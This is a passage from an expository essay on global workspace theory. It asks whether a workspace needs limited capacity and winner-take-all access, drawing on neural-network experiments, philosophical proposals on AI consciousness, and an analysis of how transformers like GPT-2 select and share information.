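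The tournament is winner-take-all, but the winner depends partly on chance. A has twice the weight of its nearest rival and still loses half the time, so weaker contents also get some time in the store. In the two-unit model of the attentional blink, by contrast, a lead of 2.5% was enough to win every time.

With ten million processors and a tenth of a second per round, a chunk needs about 2.3 seconds to reach the short-term memory. New tournaments start all the time, so a winner still arrives at every tick. Matches between ten chunks instead of two would cut the delay to about 0.7 seconds. That is still slow compared with the brain, where responses to seen and unseen words diverge after about 270 milliseconds.

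### Does it have to be one place?

Blum and Blum give two reasons for a single place: it ensures that all processors focus on the same information, and it keeps the model simple. Simplicity is a good reason for a theorist, and the Blums' later paper, *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024), also presents the machine as a minimal model, but a brain need not be minimal. The Blums also discuss Leslie Valiant's view that conscious information is small because computing resources are limited and learning imposes constraints. They find this reasonable but think focus matters more.

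The argument from focus repeats the coordination argument and has the same gap, because every processor could receive the same two chunks. The theorem doesn't require a single place either. The designer could fill two places by running two independent tournaments, and each chunk would win each place with a probability equal to its share of the total. In the example, A would take at least one place 75% of the time and both places 25% of the time. Taking both wastes a place, but a rule against duplicates could prevent it.

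The machine may already behave much like one whose store has several places. Blum and Blum point out that a few chunks cycling through the store can imitate some aspects of a larger memory. Four chunks taking turns would each return every 0.4 seconds, and each processor also stores the broadcasts it has received. So the single place limits how fast new chunks arrive more than how many chunks a processor can use together.

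### Slots that a network learns to fill

The Blums chose their rules by hand, whereas Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, trained neural networks to use a workspace. Later researchers have borrowed their design. Its specialists are either separate modules or the positions of a transformer. Such components usually exchange information in pairs, but here they write to a few shared slots and then read from them.

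To decide what to write, each slot computes a list of numbers called a query from its current content. Each module computes a key, which the slot compares with its query, and a value, which is the information on offer. The weight that slot j gives to module i is

w(j, i) = softmax over i of (query of slot j · key of module i) / √d

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and d is the length of the lists. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The candidate content for the slot is then

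Σᵢ w(j, i) × value of module i

A learned gate mixes this with what the slot held before, so the workspace has some memory.

If three modules have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the slot receives a blend of all three. Goyal and colleagues call this soft competition. They also tried a harder version in which only the k highest-scoring modules may write. With k = 2, the weights become 0.73, 0.27 and 0, which still produces a blend, and only k = 1 would be winner-take-all.

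To broadcast, the network reverses the roles. Each module computes a query and compares it with a key from each slot, which gives weights s(i, j), and then updates its state:

new state of module i = old state + Σⱼ s(i, j) × value of slot j

With several slots, one module may read mostly from the first and another mostly from the second, but with a single slot the only weight is 1, so every module receives the same message. The Blums want this kind of focus, and in this design it depends on having one slot.

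### Two slots, five slots, ten slots

In one task, the network predicts where balls bouncing in a box will go. Goyal and colleagues compared pairwise exchange with workspaces of five sizes. The middle column shows how well the network tells the balls apart internally, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Communication between modules | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise exchange | 0.276 | 0.083 |
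| 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

Goyal and colleagues see the decline at ten slots as support for a limited channel. The evidence is fairly direct, because all five workspaces share information in the same way. Extra parameters are also an unlikely explanation, since the formulas use the same learned matrices for every slot. But the best workspace has five slots, and the two-slot workspace does worse than no workspace. The sweep doesn't include a one-slot workspace, and the trend at the low end gives no reason to expect that it would do well.

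The poor result with ten slots is also odd, because a network with ten slots could in principle learn to ignore five of them and do whatever the five-slot network does. Good predictions were therefore still possible with ten slots, but the extra slots probably made them harder to learn.

This could happen in at least two ways. A network with more room might learn accidental details of its training videos that don't help with new ones. The limit would then act as a regulariser, which is anything that discourages a network from learning such details, and another regulariser might work equally well. Or training might have got stuck at a poor solution. If the ten-slot network predicted its training videos well but new videos badly, that would point to the first explanation, while bad predictions on both would point to the second.

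The best number of slots may also rise with the number of balls. Goyal and colleagues had videos with four balls and others with six to eight, so running the same sweep on each set could test this. If it does rise, the best size of five depends on the videos used and is little evidence about workspaces in general.

Changing the number of slots also changes how much the workspace can hold in total. Ten slots of 50 numbers hold as much as five slots of 100, so comparing them would separate the effect of the number of contents from the effect of the amount of information.

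### How many may write?

Goyal and colleagues varied the competition in two tasks. In the first, the network had to locate a hidden object on a grid of 36 squares at the end of a video. The workspace with soft competition was right 71.33% of the time, the one that admitted the top five positions 71.07%, and pairwise exchange 70.83%. When the network could name five squares, the workspace that admitted the top five positions did slightly better than the one with soft competition, at 88.6% against 88.3%, and pairwise exchange reached 87.8%. These differences are about as small as the reported margins of error, which go up to about half a point.

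The workspace in this task wasn't very small, either. The transformer received each video as a sequence of ten items and had eight slots for them.

The second task was to predict the next word in a large collection of articles. Four modules shared two slots, and the network did best when only the top two modules could write. This is modest evidence that some exclusion helps, but it doesn't support a single winner, because neither task included a version in which only one module could write (k = 1).

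### What replaces pairwise exchange

The other experiments compare a fixed-size workspace with direct exchange between pairs. All the results in the table come from Goyal and colleagues.

| Task | Result with a workspace, compared with pairwise exchange |
|---|---|
| Decide whether three clusters of dots form an equilateral triangle | Learned faster and reached higher accuracy |
| Answer questions about coloured shapes | Learned faster and was more accurate |
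| Generate rows of handwritten digits, pixel by pixel | Error of 0.000042 instead of 0.000050 |
| Predict the paths of bouncing balls 35 frames ahead | Smaller error, with a lead that grew over time |
| Learn one Atari game after another | Median score 1.13 times as high on the first game and 1.11 times on the second |

In the digit task, the modules also seemed to divide the labour better with a workspace. When the four modules exchanged information in pairs, one of them was active for every pixel. With a workspace, one module handled the digits near the middle of each column, while two others handled different parts of the background.

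These results favour sharing through a workspace, but they don't show that the benefit comes from its size. A workspace also lets a message combine information from more than two modules, requires the modules to use a common format, and retains what it held earlier. Goyal and colleagues tested two of these effects with the coloured shapes. When they cleared the workspace at every layer, learning became much slower. When they removed the workspace and ran pairwise exchange twice per layer, so that information from several positions could combine, performance dropped significantly.

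In a further test with the shapes, which bears more directly on the limit, the researchers gave one network both a workspace and unrestricted pairwise exchange. It learned more slowly and generalised less well than the network with only a workspace. Extra parameters cannot explain the workspace-only network's advantage, because it had fewer components. But regularisation could still explain it, or the easier pairwise route may have kept the other network from learning to use its workspace.

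In the hidden-object task, a larger transformer with separate parameters at every layer scored 70.17%, slightly less than the ordinary one, so size alone didn't help there either. Passing information through a small set of vectors didn't help much by itself. The Set Transformer, an earlier design that also does this, scored only 65.3%. Its vectors start from the same values for every input, and it doesn't keep their contents from one layer to the next.

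A small workspace does need less computation, an advantage it would clearly lose if it grew. The triangle task has 256 image patches. Comparing every patch with every patch takes 65,536 comparisons per layer, while writing to eight slots and reading from them takes about 4,096. With 256 slots, writing and reading would take 131,072, twice as many as comparing the patches directly.

Jahshan, Ben Ishay and Yavits (2026), in *MANAR*, use a bottleneck inspired by global workspace theory for much the same purpose. They can copy weights into their network from a trained transformer, which reduces the computation needed for training, and the network's time and memory use grow only in proportion to input length. They report that it matches or exceeds comparison models on language, vision and speech. This suggests that a bottleneck can be added with little or no loss of quality. These results are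 a reason to use far fewer slots than positions, but eight slots would serve this purpose about as well as one.

### Adding by counting

If the coordination argument is right, a workspace should be most useful when one step needs the result of another. In *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025) built a network that adds by counting up, as some children do. To add 3 to 5, it has to put 5 in the workspace, send it three times through a module that adds 1, and then send 8 to the output. If the sum exceeds 9, the network gives only the last digit.

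A router controls three gates, one for each module, whose values always add up to 1. The workspace content at each step is

gate₁ × input + gate₂ × result of adding 1 + gate₃ × output module's content

The gates can be partly open, so the design allows blends, but the trained router mostly opened one gate at a time. This is close to winner-take-all access, and the network learned it partly because of how the gates multiply the signal. The second gate multiplies the content both before and after the module adds 1. If the gate is at 0.9, only 81% of the content's strength survives each step, and about 15% is left after nine steps.

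The network got every sum right when the digits were in a simple code and the researchers had designed its modules by hand. It got 90.0% right when the digits were handwritten images and it had to learn the modules.

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen then tested whether it could add numbers it had never added in training. For example, they trained it on the numbers 1 to 7 and tested it on 9. It had fewer parameters than a standard transformer or an LSTM, an older kind of network for sequences, but beat both in every condition except training on 1 to 7 and testing on 8. It also took longer to answer when it had more to add, as expected if it was counting.

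The comparison isn't quite a fair test of the workspace, however. In these trials, the workspace network had the hand-designed module that adds 1, so it only needed to learn when to use it, while the other two networks had to learn addition itself. The advantage could come from having that module ready-made. A fairer comparison would give a rival network the same module, connected directly to the input and output. The researchers also didn't vary the workspace's capacity. Its ten numbers represent one digit at a time, and the task never requires two digits at once.

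### A workspace that nobody uses

Even if a network with a workspace does well, its modules may not be using what the workspace broadcasts. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, built a small language model to test this. One module has information about who holds each object, another has information about where each person is, and two more have neither but can still compete for the workspace. Each module writes a message, and the workspace broadcasts a weighted mixture of the messages to all four. The model has to combine information from the first two modules to answer "Where is the football?"

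He and Wu replace the first module's message with one from a different story. Suppose that in the original story Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The model is asked where the football is. If the second module ignores the message, the model will still answer "room". If the message already contains the answer from the other story, the model will say "kitchen". It will say "hospital" only if the second module takes Bill's name from the message and looks him up in its own memory. The model gave this third kind of answer in 97% of cases.

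Another of He and Wu's models answered every test question correctly, but one of its modules had access to all the facts. When they switched off what the modules received from the workspace, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct. When they replaced the whole broadcast with one from another story, none of the 2,048 answers changed. A network's accuracy is therefore not enough to show that its workspace helped. In the transformers that Goyal and colleagues built without pairwise exchange, information could pass between positions only through the workspace. The workspace must therefore have carried something useful, but we cannot tell what from the accuracy figures.

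He and Wu also removed the competition by giving each of the four messages, and an empty fifth option, a fixed weight of one fifth. The modules still used the broadcast in the same way, so in this model a useful broadcast doesn't depend on messages competing to enter it.

Averaging messages in a neural network can preserve each one because a message is a long list of numbers, and different modules can use different entries. If one module writes (4, 0) and another writes (0, 6), the average is (2, 3), and a reader that knows which module uses which entry can recover both. Averaging ten thermometer readings, by contrast, loses the individual readings because each is a single number. Averaging loses information only when messages need the same entries or, more generally, when there are too many messages for the length of the list.

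In He and Wu's model, only two modules had facts to contribute, so there was little crowding. He and Wu list capacity limits among the properties that researchers could test next with the same methods. A model with many more modules would be a better test of whether competition helps. If 100 modules each wrote an independent number to a list of 50 numbers, no reader could recover all 100 from a weighted sum. Admitting only a few at a time would keep those few intact.

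## A system with room to broadcast everything: is the limit essential to the theory?

In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) suggests that a future system with enough capacity to process information without making any of it wait might not need a special workspace. In his view, human brains need a selective clearing-house because too much information would overload them. An AI system with much higher capacity might make large amounts of information available to many subsystems, and could arguably be conscious of much more than people are.

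Suppose a system has 1,000 specialists, and in every cycle each one posts one message and has time to read all 1,000. The system has a shared store and it broadcasts, but it has no capacity limit, no winner and no queue. If a workspace has to be small to maintain coherence, resolve conflicts or coordinate the specialists, this system should have problems.

### Contradictions in a large store

The system would still have to choose one of the two readings of the wire cube, so that its hand and eyes act on the same one. But it could then broadcast that reading together with everything that doesn't contradict it, including the hum of the fridge and the colour of the wall.

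A global workspace may not even have to exclude the losing interpretation. A self-driving car could broadcast that a dark shape on the road has a 90% chance of being a shadow and a 10% chance of being a pedestrian. If braking counts as a loss of 1 and hitting a pedestrian as a loss of 1,000, driving on has an expected loss of 100, so the car should brake. If it broadcast only the more likely interpretation, it would treat the shape as a shadow and drive on.

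Workspace theorists can resist this step. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) quotes a 2021 paper in which Dehaene and colleagues argue that an organism cannot "stick to a diversity of probabilistic interpretations" because it has to settle on one course of action. But the car also settles on one, and it chooses better because it has both readings.

A better objection is that the alternatives multiply. If a scene has 20 parts that can each be read two ways, and the right reading of each depends on all the others, there are 2^20 combinations, about a million. With 100 parts there are more than 10^30, so even a very large system has to choose some readings before comparing every combination.

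Checking for contradictions also becomes harder as the store grows. Ten messages form 45 pairs, while 1,000 form 499,500. Checking pairs would also miss some contradictions. "Ann is older than Bob", "Bob is older than Carl" and "Carl is older than Ann" cannot all be true, although any two of them can. This is some reason to limit how much a system tries to reconcile at once, but most messages are unrelated, so the system can check them in small groups.

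### One choice for each output

The imagined system would still have to choose between "red" and "green" if it could say only one word at a time. But how many such choices it faces depends on how many of its outputs exclude each other. In a warehouse with 200 robot carts and one loading bay, the carts compete for the bay but can otherwise follow their own routes. The system can decide which cart goes next without removing any message from the message store.

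Outputs that look separate can still depend on the same resource. If two specialists each order $60 of parts from a $100 budget, the budget covers either order but not both. A system with many hidden dependencies like this may need to select one overall plan, but like the animal with a single overall aim, it could do so while its specialists shared any number of facts.

### What if the readers are limited?

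To coordinate, the specialists need a common message, but it can be a long one, like a newspaper that a whole city reads. Length becomes a problem if the specialists don't have time to use the whole message. Suppose each of the 1,000 specialists can use only four messages per cycle and picks them at random. On average, only four specialists will use any given message, and two specialists will have a message in common less than 2% of the time. They will share almost nothing, even though every message is available to all of them. A workspace that picked the same four messages for all of them would solve this.

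Real specialists would choose by relevance, which should work much better than choosing at random. The speech specialist could ignore anything unrelated to words. But relevance to one specialist is not the same as relevance to their shared task, and each specialist would have to judge relevance to the task without knowing what the others were reading.

The designers could mark a few messages as urgent so that everyone reads those first. The marked messages would then function as a small workspace inside the large store. Similarly, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note, Baars suggested in 1997 that a content may have to be in a "spotlight of attention", as well as in the workspace, before a person experiences it.

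Chalmers can answer that his system has high-capacity readers too. This is a fair reply for a system of 1,000 specialists, which would together read a million messages per cycle. But the total grows with the square of the number of specialists. The Blums' machine has more than ten million, and if each read a message from every other, they would read about 100 trillion messages per cycle, compared with ten million for a single common message. How much a system can broadcast therefore depends on how many specialists it has and how much each can read. Chalmers seems to be right that a brain's limit need not apply to a computer, but selecting what to broadcast would still be useful in large systems.

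### Three senses of "needs"

A human heart has four chambers, and any explanation of how blood moves through a human body has to include all four. But a fish pumps its blood with two, so pumping blood doesn't require four chambers. We also can't determine from measurements of human blood flow alone what something needs in order to be a heart at all.

The claim that a workspace needs a capacity limit can likewise mean three things. The first is that a theory needs the limit to explain how people behave. The case for this is good, because a theory of the human mind with no limit anywhere would wrongly predict that people see both targets in the attentional blink and do two new tasks together without delay. But the limit could lie in representations that tasks share rather than in the workspace itself.

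In the second sense, the limit is essential if a system needs it to get the benefits of a workspace. As the imagined system shows, this varies between systems and depends mainly on the processes that read the broadcast.

In the third sense of "essential", a system can't be conscious without the limit. If the theory is right, every conscious person has a limited workspace, but every conscious person also has a liver. To argue from the human data that consciousness requires the limit, a theorist has to explain why the limit matters when other features shared by all conscious people don't.

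Dehaene and Naccache call limited capacity a signature of conscious access, alongside ignition, and use it to explain human findings such as the delay between two tasks. When they list what a conscious machine would need, they name two properties, global availability and self-monitoring, and give no maximum size. This suggests they treat the limit more as a sign of consciousness than as a part of it. But they define global availability as the capacity to select information for deeper and more flexible processing, so a system that never selected anything might fail that condition however much it broadcast.

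### Limits on size and limits on entry

Other researchers do include a size limit. Butlin and colleagues proposed a list of conditions in 2023 that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe as the most influential recent treatment of what the theory requires. It has four entries:

- specialists that can work in parallel
- a workspace of limited capacity, with a bottleneck and a mechanism of selective attention
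- broadcast to all the specialists
- attention that depends on the current state of the system, so that the workspace can question specialists one after another during a complex task

The journal version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), uses such indicators to inform how confident people should be that a particular system is conscious. A system without the limit would therefore be a weaker candidate for consciousness, but the list alone would not rule it out.

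Butlin and colleagues require the workspace to have less capacity than the specialists that feed it have combined. They argue that a small workspace takes fewer resources than exchange between every pair of specialists, that it forces a system to learn compact representations that work across different senses, and that it creates a need for selective attention. These sensible engineering reasons support the limit in the second sense of "needs". They support it in the third sense only if whatever makes a workspace efficient also makes it conscious.

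Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the claim that a global workspace must have limited capacity. They imagine a person whose working memory grows from seven items to ten thousand, and they judge that she would become "superconscious" instead of losing consciousness. They add that a workspace of any size could have attention, compact representations and efficient sharing. That seems right for attention, but a workspace with too many slots no longer saves computation, as in the triangle task.

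They do keep a bottleneck at the entrance, where contents compete, which they say forces the system to classify some information as more important. They say consciousness also brings coherence, coordination and error correction. These benefits depend on attention that the workspace directs and on work done inside it, such as making the contents fit together.

Their own design shows how a limit on entry differs from a limit on size. It is a language agent, a program that stores its observations, beliefs and plans as text and uses a language model to reason about them. One specialist handles perceptions, another handles beliefs, and a third handles desires and plans. At regular intervals, a competition function picks 50 items to enter the workspace. Ten are the most salient perceptions, and the other 40 are the beliefs, desires and plans that score highest for importance, relevance and recency.

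Only 50 items could enter the workspace at a time, but if none left, it could hold 10,000 after 200 rounds. For readers who want a fixed size, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer an extra rule that ranks new items against the current contents and keeps the best 50. Even with this rule, access is far from winner-take-all, because 50 items win. Perceptions also have reserved places, so a dull perception can enter ahead of an important belief.

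Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's thought experiment can also be turned against the bottleneck. Suppose the designers widen the entrance from 50 items to 51, then 52, until everything gets in. It is hard to believe that consciousness would vanish when the last item gained entry. Classification doesn't require a limit either, since an email program can rank 1,000 messages by importance and still show all of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that competition is too basic to the theory to be tested this way, as they say about the parallel specialists. But then their reason for keeping it would come from the theory rather than the thought experiment.

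The theory does give a reason, because it uses entry to the workspace to explain why only some contents are conscious. In a system that broadcasts everything, only the internal workings of each specialist would remain unconscious. A person built this way would be conscious of every correction to her posture and every output of her grammar specialist. Chalmers's suggestion allows for this, since his system would be conscious of much more than we are. A theorist who thinks that a content becomes conscious by winning a competition for access would have to say that this system broadcasts a great deal and is conscious of none of it. It will be hard to decide between these views with experiments on people, because according to the theory the contents that win are the same ones the brain broadcasts.

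Some researchers combine the two views. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory as the claim that consciousness is "simply a mechanism for sharing information" widely, but it also describes a small stage for which contents compete, and its own indicators include attentional competition that forms "a routing bottleneck". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the 2023 list with two others, from VanRullen and Kanai (2021) and Juliani and colleagues (2022). Neither of these two limits the size of the workspace, but both require selective attention.

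| Proposal | Must the workspace be limited in size? | Must something select among contents? |
|---|---|---|
| Butlin and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| VanRullen and Kanai | No | Yes |
| Juliani and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | No | Yes |
| Chalmers's suggestion | No | Perhaps not |

Selection has much wider support than a size limit, and none of these proposals requires a single winner.

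### How tight would the limit have to be?

Anyone who requires a size limit has to say how small the workspace must be. This is an instance of what Shevlin calls the specificity problem in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021). Scientists developed most theories of consciousness by studying people, but other animals and machines are unlikely to have exactly the same architecture. A theory therefore has to specify which features of the human architecture matter and how closely another system must match them. *The specificity problem* (2022), a blog post about Shevlin's paper, applies this to the global workspace by asking how simple the information sharing could be and whether particular specialized processes found in humans, such as those for planning or self-awareness, are necessary.

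If the theory's conditions are too loose, very simple systems can meet them. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a network of two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace. This network meets the theory's functional criteria, but few people would call it conscious. Butlin and colleagues' capacity condition is also loose on its own, because a workspace that held 999 of 1,000 messages would satisfy it.

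Using a human figure would be stricter, but that figure could be one content at a time, the three or four working memory slots that Dehaene and Naccache give, or the seven or fewer that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use. If the standard were four, a person who could hold five items would fail it, which is absurd. If smaller were always better, the Blums' machine, with its single chunk, would be a better candidate than a human being.

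It is also unclear whether the limit should be an absolute number of messages or a share of the total. With four slots, a system of ten specialists can broadcast 40% of their messages at once, while a system of ten million can broadcast 0.00004%. With four million slots, the larger system would also broadcast 40%, making it as selective as the small one in relative terms despite having a million times the capacity. The arguments about limited readers favour an absolute standard, since a specialist that can use only four messages cannot use four million, whatever share of the total they are. The argument that a bottleneck forces a system to set priorities fits a relative standard better.

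One response is to read the theory cautiously, as claiming only that a global broadcast network is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adults. The theory then has no consequences for the imagined system, which broadcasts everything. *On the utility of toy models* contrasts this reading with a more ambitious one, a distinction it takes from the philosopher Jonathan Birch. On the ambitious reading, specialists that compete for a workspace, together with the capacity for global broadcast, could count as evidence of consciousness in other systems too. Even this would not cover the imagined system, because its specialists don't compete.

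Shevlin prefers a modified version of Birch's "theory-light" approach, which relies on only weak theoretical assumptions. For capacity, that could mean studying what changes with the number of slots instead of searching for a correct number. In the colour experiment by Merikle and colleagues, volunteers could use a word in a strategy that went against habit only when they saw the word. Researchers could test whether machines with workspaces of different sizes can do the same. If the ability appeared with four slots and disappeared with 4,000, that would be some reason to think the limit matters outside the human case. If it appeared with both, the figure of three or four would look more like a fact about people.

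## The transformer's design: is there a single stage where one content wins?

Engineers developed the transformer, the design behind most large language models, to translate text, but it may still contain a global workspace. For one of its stages to be a workspace in the strict sense, that stage would have to select a single content through one contest for the whole system and make that content available to all the specialists.

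### How a transformer produces a word

The sizes in this section are from the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Current models are much larger, but these sizes make the arithmetic easier.

Suppose the text so far is "Ann put the key in the drawer. Later she opened the". The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. For each token, the model looks up a list of 768 numbers that represents it and adds a second list that represents its position in the text. The sum is the starting content of the residual stream at that position.

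The residual streams then pass through 12 layers, and each layer changes them in two steps. First, 12 attention heads at each position bring in information only from that position and earlier ones. At the last position, for example, one head might pick up "drawer" as something that can be opened. Then a small feedforward network processes each position separately. Both steps add their results to the stream.

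After the last layer, the model uses the stream at the last position to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most probable one. It adds this token, say "drawer", to the text, and the process starts again with the longer text. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compare the possible continuations to a branching tree, and this procedure follows a single path through it.

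### Thousands of small contests

The attention heads are natural candidates for the specialists, and there is competition inside each of them. A head at position t gives each position s, up to and including t, the weight

softmax over s of (query at t · key at s) / √64

where 64 is the length of each query and key. Goyal and colleagues' slots use the same kind of formula. The weights add up to 1, so a head that takes more from "drawer" has to take less from "key". If three positions have final scores of 5, 1 and 0, the first gets about 98% of the weight, which is close to winner-take-all.

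But each head has a separate contest at every position in every layer. When the text reaches GPT-2's maximum length of 1,024 tokens, that makes

12 × 12 × 1,024 = 147,456

contests, although the 144 at the first position have only one candidate. Nothing forces them to agree. At the last position, one head may take nearly everything from "drawer" while another takes nearly everything from "Ann". This is like the British general election, with far more constituencies and no government to form afterwards.

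Chandaria and colleagues conclude that attention involves no genuine competition for a limited resource, because the model computes all the weights in parallel and no bottleneck forces it to select. This is too strong for a single head, where contents compete for shares of a fixed total weight, but it is right for the whole system, because a content that gets little weight in one head can get more in another, and the model can use the outputs of both heads.

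### Adding without excluding

The residual stream collects the results of these contests, so it might be the place where one of them finally wins. At each position, a layer changes the stream as follows:

new stream = old stream + outputs of the 12 heads + output of the feedforward network

This sum doesn't select a single winner, since adding one content doesn't automatically remove the others. If one head adds 4 to the first number in the list and another adds 6 to the second, later layers can read both. A component can remove a content by adding its negative, but the model has to learn to do this for particular contents.

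Contents compete somewhat, though indirectly, because the model rescales the stream to a standard size before a component reads it. As a simplified example, suppose the stream contains 3 and 4 in two places and zeros elsewhere. Its length is 5, so a component reads 0.6 and 0.8. If a head then adds 12 in a third place, the length rises to 13, and the component reads 0.23, 0.31 and 0.92. The new content has weakened the old contents but not removed them.

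In 2023, Butlin and colleagues considered whether the residual stream could be a workspace. In its favour, the parts that write to it are larger than the stream. In GPT-2 small, the heads and feedforward networks at one position have 46,080 internal values between them, 60 times as many as the stream. But the stream is as wide as the model's input, so Butlin and colleagues doubt that it is a bottleneck.

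Butlin and colleagues' more basic objection is that specialists receive nothing back from the stream after they write to it. A head in layer 5 adds its result to the stream, but only later components can read the updated stream. If each specialist belongs to one layer, the stream doesn't broadcast to all of them. If a specialist can extend over several layers, the stream connecting those layers becomes part of the specialist, and there is no separate workspace. Butlin and colleagues therefore find only a relatively weak case that these models meet any of the workspace conditions.

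The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the case weak for much the same reasons. It says the J-space may be an exception. The J-space, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes, is a small set of internal states that express what a model is disposed to put into words.

A narrow stage is easy to add to a transformer. Perceiver IO, a relative of the transformer, uses attention to collect information from inputs such as images and text into a smaller shared array. Chalmers cites Juliani, Kanai and Sasai, who argue that Perceiver IO implements many aspects of a global workspace. Butlin and colleagues think it lacks broadcast, because the input modules generally receive nothing back and only one output module, selected by a query supplied with the input, uses the result.

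### How far a state can travel

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes information that attention heads write to the stream as globally available to later layers, although only within a forward pass, which is one run through the layers. Even within that run, information in GPT-2 small can reach only the same position and later ones. At full length, the model has 12 × 1,024 = 12,288 combinations of a layer and a position. The state at position 500 after layer 6 can affect the six remaining layers at positions 500 to 1,024, which is 6 × 525 = 3,150 combinations, or about 26% of the total.

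Results from later layers reach even less of the system. A result computed in layer 12, the last layer, can't directly affect any other position because no later attention head can read it. At the last position, the model can use that result only to choose the next token.

This does create a bottleneck, since everything that influences the next token has to pass through one list of 768 numbers, the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. But this list can favour several tokens at once, and only the output step uses it. Selection and broadcast both happen afterwards.

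### One token for the whole system

Token sampling is the stage that comes closest to winner-take-all access. Each step has a single selection for the whole system, in which one of 50,257 candidate tokens enters the text whole and the others stay out. Random sampling also resembles the Blums' tournament, because each candidate's chance of winning equals its share of the total.

The winner is very small. Choosing among 50,257 tokens conveys at most

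log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits

where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A predictable token conveys much less. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%, the choice conveys about 0.08 bits on average.

At the next step, the chosen token enters below the first layer, so all 144 heads at the new position, and at every later one, can use it. This largely answers the objection that specialists get nothing back, because a head in layer 5 can help choose "drawer" at one step and use it as input at the next. A result from layer 12 can return to layer 1 only through the token. Sampling a token therefore both selects the output and makes it available to all the heads, unlike selection in the basal ganglia.

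This helps with tasks whose steps have to be done in order. If the model writes down "6" before it compares 4 + 2 with 5, an internal state that only roughly represented 6 becomes an exact symbol, which all 12 layers can use in the comparison. Like the threshold in Zylberberg and colleagues' theory, writing down the symbol keeps small errors from building up.

It is less clear whether this loop is enough for the neuronal version of the theory. In their 2026 commentary, Dehaene and Naccache note that feedback loops keep the brain's workspace active, while a transformer only reacts to input. They accept that two features may reduce this difference. Successive layers can carry out successive steps, so depth may partly replace time, and a model that keeps producing tokens has a loop. Chalmers calls the reuse of past outputs a limited form of recurrence, and Chandaria and colleagues call it a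 very shallow form of iteration.

Another difference is that the model selects tokens only when it writes. When it reads a question of 1,000 tokens, the tokens are already chosen, and it can process all 1,000 positions in parallel. It may have to work out whether "bank" means a river bank or a place for money, but it can do this without selecting a token.

A new token does not replace the previous one. In Baars's auditorium, a message has to leave the blackboard to make room for a rival, but GPT-2 small still has access to every token in a 1,024-token text, which could convey almost 16,000 bits in total. The model limits how many tokens can enter at each step much more strictly than how many it can hold. The winning token at any given step may also be a word such as "of", which is not a coherent interpretation of the world in Baars's sense.

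### Danke schön, Vielen Dank

Still, the sampled token does help with coherence. Gu, Bradbury and colleagues (2017) show why in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*. To speed up translation, they tried to produce all the words of a sentence at once, without using earlier sampled tokens to choose later ones.

In German, "Thank you" can be "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank". Suppose the two are equally likely, as in the version of this example in *Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation* (2022). A model that chooses each word independently then has four possible outputs:

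| | Second word "schön" (1/2) | Second word "Dank" (1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| First word "Danke" (1/2) | Danke schön: 1/4 | Danke Dank: 1/4 |
| First word "Vielen" (1/2) | Vielen schön: 1/4 | Vielen Dank: 1/4 |

Half the outputs are wrong, although each word is a reasonable choice on its own. The Necker cube's corners pose the same problem, and the earlier formula, 2 × (1/2)^k, also gives one half for k = 2. Gu and colleagues compare such a model to a panel of translators who each supply one word without knowing what the others have chosen.

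A model that writes one token after another uses

P(both words) = P(first word) × P(second word, given the first)

Once the model has written "Danke", it can give "schön" a probability of 1 and "Dank" a probability of 0. The first choice conveys only one bit, but that is enough for the model to pick a second word that fits the first.

The program could have produced a coherent sentence without discarding "Vielen". Translation programs often use beam search, which keeps several unfinished translations and picks the best one later. With room for two, the program could extend "Danke" to "Danke schön" and "Vielen" to "Vielen Dank" side by side. Both are coherent because each second word depends only on the first word of its own sentence. Coherence therefore requires that the words within a sentence depend on each other and that the alternatives stay separate, but the program doesn't have to choose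 between them until it gives someone the translation.

Gu and colleagues instead gave all the positions a shared plan. Before producing any German words, their model predicts how many each English token will need. For "Thank you." the plan might be two for "Thank", none for "you" and one for the full stop. The plan prevents many mismatches, but the model can still mix the two German phrases because both fit the plan. They therefore also trained the model on translations from an ordinary transformer, which translates a given sentence the same way every time. This makes the model less likely to mix two versions.

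With these changes, their model translated with about a tenth of the delay. In the best case, it lost only 2.0 points on BLEU, a 0-to-100 score of how closely a translation matches human ones. This suggests that a system can get most of the coherence without choosing its words one at a time. However, the training examples came from an ordinary transformer that did choose words one at a time, so part of the coherence may have come from its choices.

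### What gets past the token

If the sampled token were a true bottleneck, nothing could get from one step to the next except through it. But when a model writes, it normally stores the keys and values that its heads computed at earlier positions, and the heads at each new position read them. For GPT-2 small, that comes to

12 layers × 12 heads × 2 × 64 = 18,432

numbers for every position, next to a token that conveys at most 15.6 bits.

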